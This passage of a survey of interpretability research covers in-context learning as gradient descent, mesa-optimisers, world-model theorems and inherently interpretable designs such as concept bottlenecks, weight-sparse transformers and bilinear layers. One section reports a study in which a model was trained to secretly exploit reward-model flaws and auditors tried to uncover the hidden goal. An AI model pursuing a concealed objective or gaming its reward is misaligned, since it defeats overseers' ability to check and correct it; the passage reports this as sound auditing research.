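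With two examples of the rule y = 2x, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and a learning rate of 0.2, the first layer computes W = 0.1 × (2·1 + 4·2) = 1. For x = 3 it predicts 3, but the correct answer is 6. The layer also subtracts its predictions for the two examples from their y values, which leaves 1 and 2. A second layer repeats the calculation on these remainders and adds 0.1 × (1·1 + 2·2) = 0.5 to W. A third adds 0.25. The prediction for x = 3 goes from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25, and each layer halves the error.

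Training a one-layer model produced weights that matched the hand-built ones after a correction for scale, and the two models made similar errors on inputs outside the training range. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, on suitable data, a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one step of gradient descent. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to transform the inputs between steps, which speeds up the descent.

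When inputs and outputs came as separate tokens, a two-layer model matched one step of gradient descent, not two. It seems to have used its first layer to join each input to its output, much as a previous-token head combines information from adjacent tokens for an induction head to use. The match was weaker with ordinary attention. Von Oswald and colleagues studied small models and simple regression problems, and they expect their account to explain only part of what language models do.

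### Does this make a network an optimiser?

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained network that itself searches for options that score well on some objective. They worried that this objective might differ from the one used in training.

Von Oswald's group applies the term to its transformers. This seems generous for a single layer, since the same formula describes a sum of the examples' outputs weighted by each input's similarity to the new one, with no comparison of options. The term fits better with several layers, because each layer improves on the previous result. But the objective, the squared error, is the same for every input and never appears as an activation. A probe could find the remainders after each step, but the researchers had to study the weights to find out what the steps were minimising.

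*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* argues that fitting a line to data is not agent behaviour, and presents the Sokoban network as the first clear case of an agent that is a mesa-optimiser. The network compares candidate routes and follows the one it selects, but it is more debatable whether it represents its objective, because no separate activation encodes its preference for short routes.

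### An objective that training hid

Anthropic has also tested whether auditors can find a goal that a language model conceals. In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, then trained it to secretly exploit most of those flaws. One flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Researchers later repeated this kind of training with the misaligned Haiku model. The 2025 model also exploited flaws that it had only read about, which suggests that it had a general aim of getting high scores from reward models rather than a set of separate habits.

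Four teams who did not know the secret then investigated the model. Three discovered the secret using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth had no access to the weights or the training data.

The model's aim was constant, which should have made it hard to find. But the model's knowledge about reward models is relevant only to some texts, so the dictionary entries for that knowledge vary from text to text. A goal learned from rewards alone, without documents describing it, might produce no such entries. Finding this kind of planted objective is therefore weak evidence that the same tools would find one that arose by itself.

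### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide range of goals must contain a model of its environment. An agent is good enough if its chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for some small δ.

The proof derives a model of the environment from the agent's choices. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with a probability that the agent learned in training but we don't know. Before ten pulls, the agent has to bet, through its first action, on whether the door will open more than k times or at most k times. If it always picks the likelier side, and bets on "more than 6" but against "more than 7", the probability must lie between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pulls narrow the range, and similar bets about every action in every situation together provide this model.

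The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and can observe everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and requires less generality of the agent.

But the theorem shows only that someone could work out a model of the environment from the agent's choices, not that the model can be read from the agent's activations. The procedure would work just as well on an enormous table that listed the best action for every goal and situation, and such a table would have no hidden units to inspect.

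The theorem also implies little about an agent with one fixed goal, such as the Sokoban network. Researchers found that network's partial model of the game only by studying its weights. The procedure would not reveal a goal that training had built into the agent, because the person who asks the questions supplies the goals.

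## Can a network be built so that its features are easier to inspect?

The tools described so far are applied to a network that has already been trained. Some researchers instead constrain a network before or during training so that its parts are easier to inspect. Their designs differ in how much of the computation they constrain, which has a large effect on their drawbacks.

### Named concepts in one layer

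A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first predicts a list of concepts that people have chosen and named. It then computes its answer from those predictions alone, in the original version with a weighted sum. Suppose the concepts are "wheel" (c₁), "windscreen" (c₂) and "handles" (c₃), and the score for "car" is

2c₁ + 3c₂ − 4c₃ − 3.

If the model predicts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is 1.8 + 2.4 − 0.4 − 3 = 0.8, and a positive score means "car". The first three terms show how much each concept contributed. A user who notices that the object does have handles can set c₃ to 1, which lowers the score to −2.8.

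Training lowers two losses, one for the concepts and one for the answer, so it requires a label for every concept as well as for the answer. The constraint covers only one layer, so the network that predicts "windscreen" from the pixels can be as deep and hard to read as any other. If the list of concepts leaves out one the task needs, accuracy should fall.

Accuracy often falls less than it should when the concepts leave out information the task needs, because a concept's predicted value can carry information that its name doesn't cover. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose the task is to tell cars from wheelbarrows and the only concept is "wheel", which is present in every photograph. Knowing that a wheel is present doesn't help, so the model should do no better than guessing. But if the model predicts a value c₁ for "wheel" of 0.95 for cars and 0.90 for wheelbarrows, a final layer that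 computes 200c₁ − 185 gives 5 for every car and −5 for every wheelbarrow. The model then classifies every photograph correctly, and its concept predictions still look excellent because they are all close to 1.

Leakage also undermines users' ability to correct these models, which is what makes them attractive. If a user sees a wheel value of 0.90 for a wheelbarrow and changes it to 1 because the wheel is plainly there, the score rises to 15 and the model classifies the wheelbarrow as a car.

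Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in this example, but the model could no longer do the task. Training the concept layer first and freezing it also helps, because errors in the answer then can't change the concept values. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that learned concept values can encode information beyond the named concepts, and that the obvious remedies don't fully work.

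### A bottleneck in a language model

A language model needs more concepts than a short list can cover. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter text diffusion model from the company Guide Labs. They collected free-form tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens.

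The concept layer sits between the last transformer layer and the output. In simplified form, it writes the final vector as

h = c₁e₁ + … + cₙeₙ + r,

where cᵢ is the strength of a named concept, eᵢ is its direction, and r is everything the named concepts leave out. The logit of a token is the dot product of h with that token's output vector w, so it splits exactly into c₁(e₁·w) + … + cₙ(eₙ·w) + r·w. If "legal language" has a strength of 0.8 and its direction has a dot product of 3 with the vector for "plaintiff", it adds 2.4 to that token's logit. Raising or lowering the strength steers the text.

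Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of training compute. They report that the layer causes a small loss of efficiency that stays constant with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and sent a larger share of each prediction through them. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The developer made these measurements itself and also chose the measures of interpretability.

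Information can also leak through the remainder r. Steerling builds on an earlier design by Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and others, which adds a penalty that pushes the directions of unnamed concepts towards right angles with those of the named ones. This keeps the directions apart, but an unnamed concept could still be active on exactly the same texts as "legal language" and carry some of the information that the named concept should carry.

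The layer's position is a more serious limit for anyone looking for plans, because the exact sum describes only the last step before the output. If the model chose a rhyme before it began the line, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit", the sum could show which concepts favour the next word, but not how or when the model chose the rhyme.

### Setting most weights to zero

Leo Gao's group at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each unit then has only a few input and output connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many units.

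To measure the benefit, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it with every other unit frozen at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary (dense) model that predicts code equally well.

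The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first MLP, one unit is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first unit as its key and the second as its value, which lets it find the opening mark and copy its type to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections in total, including these nine, so a researcher might be able to find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

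A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for a simple list with one bracket among 10. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the size of the circuit, because the researchers used the circuit to predict errors that they had not looked for when they extracted it.

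Other circuits were messier. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

### The price of sparsity

Gao and colleagues found that removing more weights from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improved both. But they could not scale the models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights and keep them interpretable, and these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability.

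Better software could reduce this inefficiency, but the hardware limits how much. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits built for this can do about 16 times as much arithmetic as the rest of the chip, but they work poorly on a matrix whose non-zero entries are scattered. Gao and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, so a frontier model is unlikely to be built this way.

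### Can a small circuit mislead?

The circuits come from a search for the smallest set of units that does the task, and this search can find a circuit that the full model doesn't use. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about 10 units.

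Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. The two people always had opposite genders in the sentences used for the search, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. This shortcut always fails when both people have the same gender. The full model got 81% of those cases right, so it can't have relied on the shortcut, but the search often returned a circuit that got nearly all of them wrong.

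Some units changed meaning in the extracted circuit. One was active on male names in the full model, but in the circuit it took negative values on female names, so a researcher who saw only the circuit would describe it wrongly.

These failures may be partly due to a change in method. Drori set the removed units to zero, which gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao's group set them to their average values. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but that they would have needed about 100 units for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Drori attributes the failures to the search for circuits rather than to sparse training. But the 16-fold difference also depends on a search of this kind, and nobody has repeated the comparison with a method that penalises unfaithful circuits.

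### One weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single MLP weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change, rather than searching for circuits. A language model then proposes a short rule describing these places, such as "inside quotation marks". The researchers accept the rule only if restoring the weight where the rule holds undoes at least 75% of the damage, restoring it only where the rule doesn't hold undoes at most 25%, and the rule covers no more than half of the text.

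These are the shares of non-zero weights whose rules passed reliably on new text:

| Model | Weights that pass |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison, because those models share an architecture and a training corpus. Sparsity raised the share about sixfold. Code may simply be easier to describe with short rules than stories are, which could explain some of the gap between the first two rows. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31%.)

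By this test, at least 85% of the surviving weights in each sparse model have no reliable short description. Many of these weights have little measurable effect. Among the sparse models' weights with a large effect, about a quarter pass the test. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Layers that multiply

In an MLP with ReLU, the set of active units changes from input to input, so we can't work out what the layer does from its weights alone. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, by Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), studies a layer without this complication. Each hidden unit takes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them:

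gₐ = (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x).

Output a is the sum of wₐᵢvₐⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs of inputs i and j. The layer can therefore be written as a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional table of numbers with one entry for each output and pair of inputs.

To study one output, such as the score for the digit 5, a researcher combines the slices of this table into a single matrix Q, so that the score is xᵀQx. The order of a pair doesn't matter, so Q can be made symmetric, and a standard theorem then gives

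xᵀQx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …,

where the eigenvectors q₁, q₂ and so on are directions at right angles to each other and the eigenvalues λ are fixed numbers. Each term depends on one direction only. The directions with the largest eigenvalues are candidate features, and finding them requires no input data.

XOR is a simple case. A unit with w = v = (1, −1) computes (x₁ − x₂)², which is 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four combinations of two bits. Its matrix has a single non-zero eigenvalue, and the eigenvector points along (1, −1), the difference between the two bits. The product x₁x₂, which is AND for two bits, takes two eigenvectors:

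x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the main eigenvectors looked like pieces of digits. For the digit 5, two of them matched its top stroke at different heights. Keeping only a handful per digit preserved almost all of the accuracy, and the main eigenvectors were similar in networks trained separately. In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to design a pattern that made the network misread digits, and they did so without running the network.

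The method also solved a version of a puzzle in which researchers had to find the hidden rule that a network used to label digits. An earlier solution to the original puzzle had combined several techniques and used the training data. In a bilinear network trained on the same task, one eigenvector stood out and matched the secret target image. The method doesn't work on the puzzle's original network, which wasn't bilinear.

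Performance is only slightly worse. After training on the same amount of text, a six-layer language model with about 30 million parameters had a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 with SwiGLU layers, which many current models use. After the same training time, the difference was 0.001. Pearce and colleagues also converted an already trained model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually removing its non-linearity, which raised its loss by about 0.05.

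The researchers analysed language models with up to 335 million parameters. In the middle of a deep model, it is not known in advance which output directions matter, so they took the directions from sparse autoencoders, which again depend on data. For most of these features, two eigenvectors were enough to predict how strong the feature was when active, with a correlation above 0.75. One feature was active at words like "not" and made positive words more likely if the preceding text was negative. Its matrix showed that it needed both the negation and the negative text, much like an AND.

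The simple form applies to only one layer at a time. Two bilinear layers in a row compute products of four inputs, and ten compute products of up to 1,024, so no comparable list of eigenvectors describes the whole stack. Attention and normalisation between the layers complicate the analysis further. An eigenvector also doesn't have to correspond to a single concept, because overlapping features can't all be at right angles to each other, as the eigenvectors are.

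### Making single units meaningful

Other designs are meant to make each hidden unit, or each small group of units, represent one feature. In 2022, Elhage and others at Anthropic replaced the usual activation function with the softmax linear unit, which multiplies each unit's input by its softmax weight across the layer. In a layer of eight units, a feature with strength 4 on one unit produces an output of about 3.5, while the same feature spread over four units, at strength 2 each, produces 0.44 per unit. This favors keeping a feature on one unit.

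In most of the models, the share of units that people could easily interpret rose from about 35% to 60%, with little loss of performance. But to avoid a larger loss, the researchers had to add a normalisation step after the activation function, and this step can amplify the weak, spread-out signals again. They suspected that the design made some features easier to see while hiding others.

*Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) takes a stricter approach and lets only a fixed number of units in each MLP be active at once. Its main model scored 0.866 on an automatic test of how well short explanations fit the units. Heap's group found that such scores can be about as high for random networks, so the small circuits that the paper reports are more informative. The paper also finds that a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity, following a power law. If this holds in larger models,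 sparse activations would require much less compute than sparse weights.

Mixture-of-experts models offer a similar opportunity if the experts are small enough, since an ordinary expert contributes to thousands of features. Monet, which Jungwoo Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, has 262,144 experts in each layer. It builds them by pairing 512 half-experts of one kind with 512 of another, so it stores only 1,024 parts. The researchers trained versions with up to 4.1 billion parameters and could remove knowledge of a subject by switching off the experts associated with it. But because the experts share halves, they can't be fully independent. MoE-X, from 2025, instead uses ReLU inside the experts and sends each token to the experts likely to have the fewest active units. In small models of chess and text, its developers report better predictions than GPT-2's and units that are easier to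 explain than sparse autoencoder features.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which Ziming Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, move the non-linearity from the units to the connections. Each connection applies its own trained curve to one number, and the units only add up the results. Such a network can multiply two numbers by using

xy = ½[(x + y)² − (x² + y²)].

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) learns a curve for each connection between units. To multiply x and y, it needs two hidden units, one for x + y and one for x² + y². A researcher can plot the curves, recognise straight lines and parabolas, and write down the formula. This works well for small problems in science. Liu's group reported that KANs typically trained ten times slower than multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with the same number of parameters, and a later comparison by Runpeng Yu and colleagues found that MLPs did better on most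 tasks other than fitting formulas. Larger KANs are also harder to read, because connecting two layers of 4,096 units takes nearly 17 million curves.

### Programs inside ordinary transformers

A constraint may be unnecessary if training already produces a simple algorithm. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) looks for such algorithms in small, ordinary transformers. RASP is a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. One operation selects positions to attend to, another averages values over them, and others work on each position separately. To find the most common letter in "aab", a program can select every position, average the letters to get ⅔ for a and ⅓ for b, and output the letter with the larger value.

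The first step rewrites the whole transformer as a program whose variables refer to tokens and positions instead of arbitrary directions. This translation is exact if linear operations can replace the model's normalisation, but the program's size grows exponentially with the number of layers. The second step removes every part that has little effect on the output and, where possible, replaces tables of weights with simple operations such as "key equals query". Huang and colleagues accept the result if it gives the same answers as the model on at least 90% of inputs.

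The method often recovered short programs from models that also worked on inputs longer than those in training. These included programs for counting letters, matching brackets, and copying with an induction head. It found no such program for models that failed on longer inputs. Both groups had the same architecture, so whether a readable program existed depended on what training had produced. The models were small and were trained only on formal tasks. A 90% match also leaves room for the program to miss rare behaviour, where a hidden goal would be likely to show.

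### Where does the complexity go?

Madsen and colleagues argue that tools applied after training have a structural weakness, because the model was not trained to make their explanations valid. Gao and colleagues also object that circuits built from dictionary features abstract away computations that researchers only partly understand.

A built-in constraint doesn't necessarily make a network easier to inspect, because the complexity can move elsewhere. In a concept bottleneck, it can move into the layers below, the remainder or the exact values of the concepts. In a bilinear model, it moves into the way layers combine. Weight sparsity leaves fewer places where complexity can remain, but it has by far the largest reported penalty. This probably explains why a concept layer could scale to eight billion parameters while weight-sparse models remain at tens of millions. Most of Steerling is as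 hard to read as any other transformer, so its results don't refute the claim that readable models perform worse.

Supporters also disagree about whose concepts a model should use. Pearce and colleagues object that predefined concepts require labelled data and usually reduce accuracy. They would rather extract the concepts that a model learns by itself. A bottleneck has labels only for concepts its designers thought of, and these would presumably not include a deceptive plan. Gao and colleagues consider the more pessimistic possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

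As a compromise, Gao's group trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the "type of quotation mark" channel in a four-layer sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. A second test, on colons, showed a weaker effect. The group suggests training such a sparse partner only on a narrow set of texts, such as those involving deception, so that it doesn't have to cover everything the dense model does. But each bridge is, as they note, a kind of sparse autoencoder, so the method again depends on a tool that researchers fit to a finished model.
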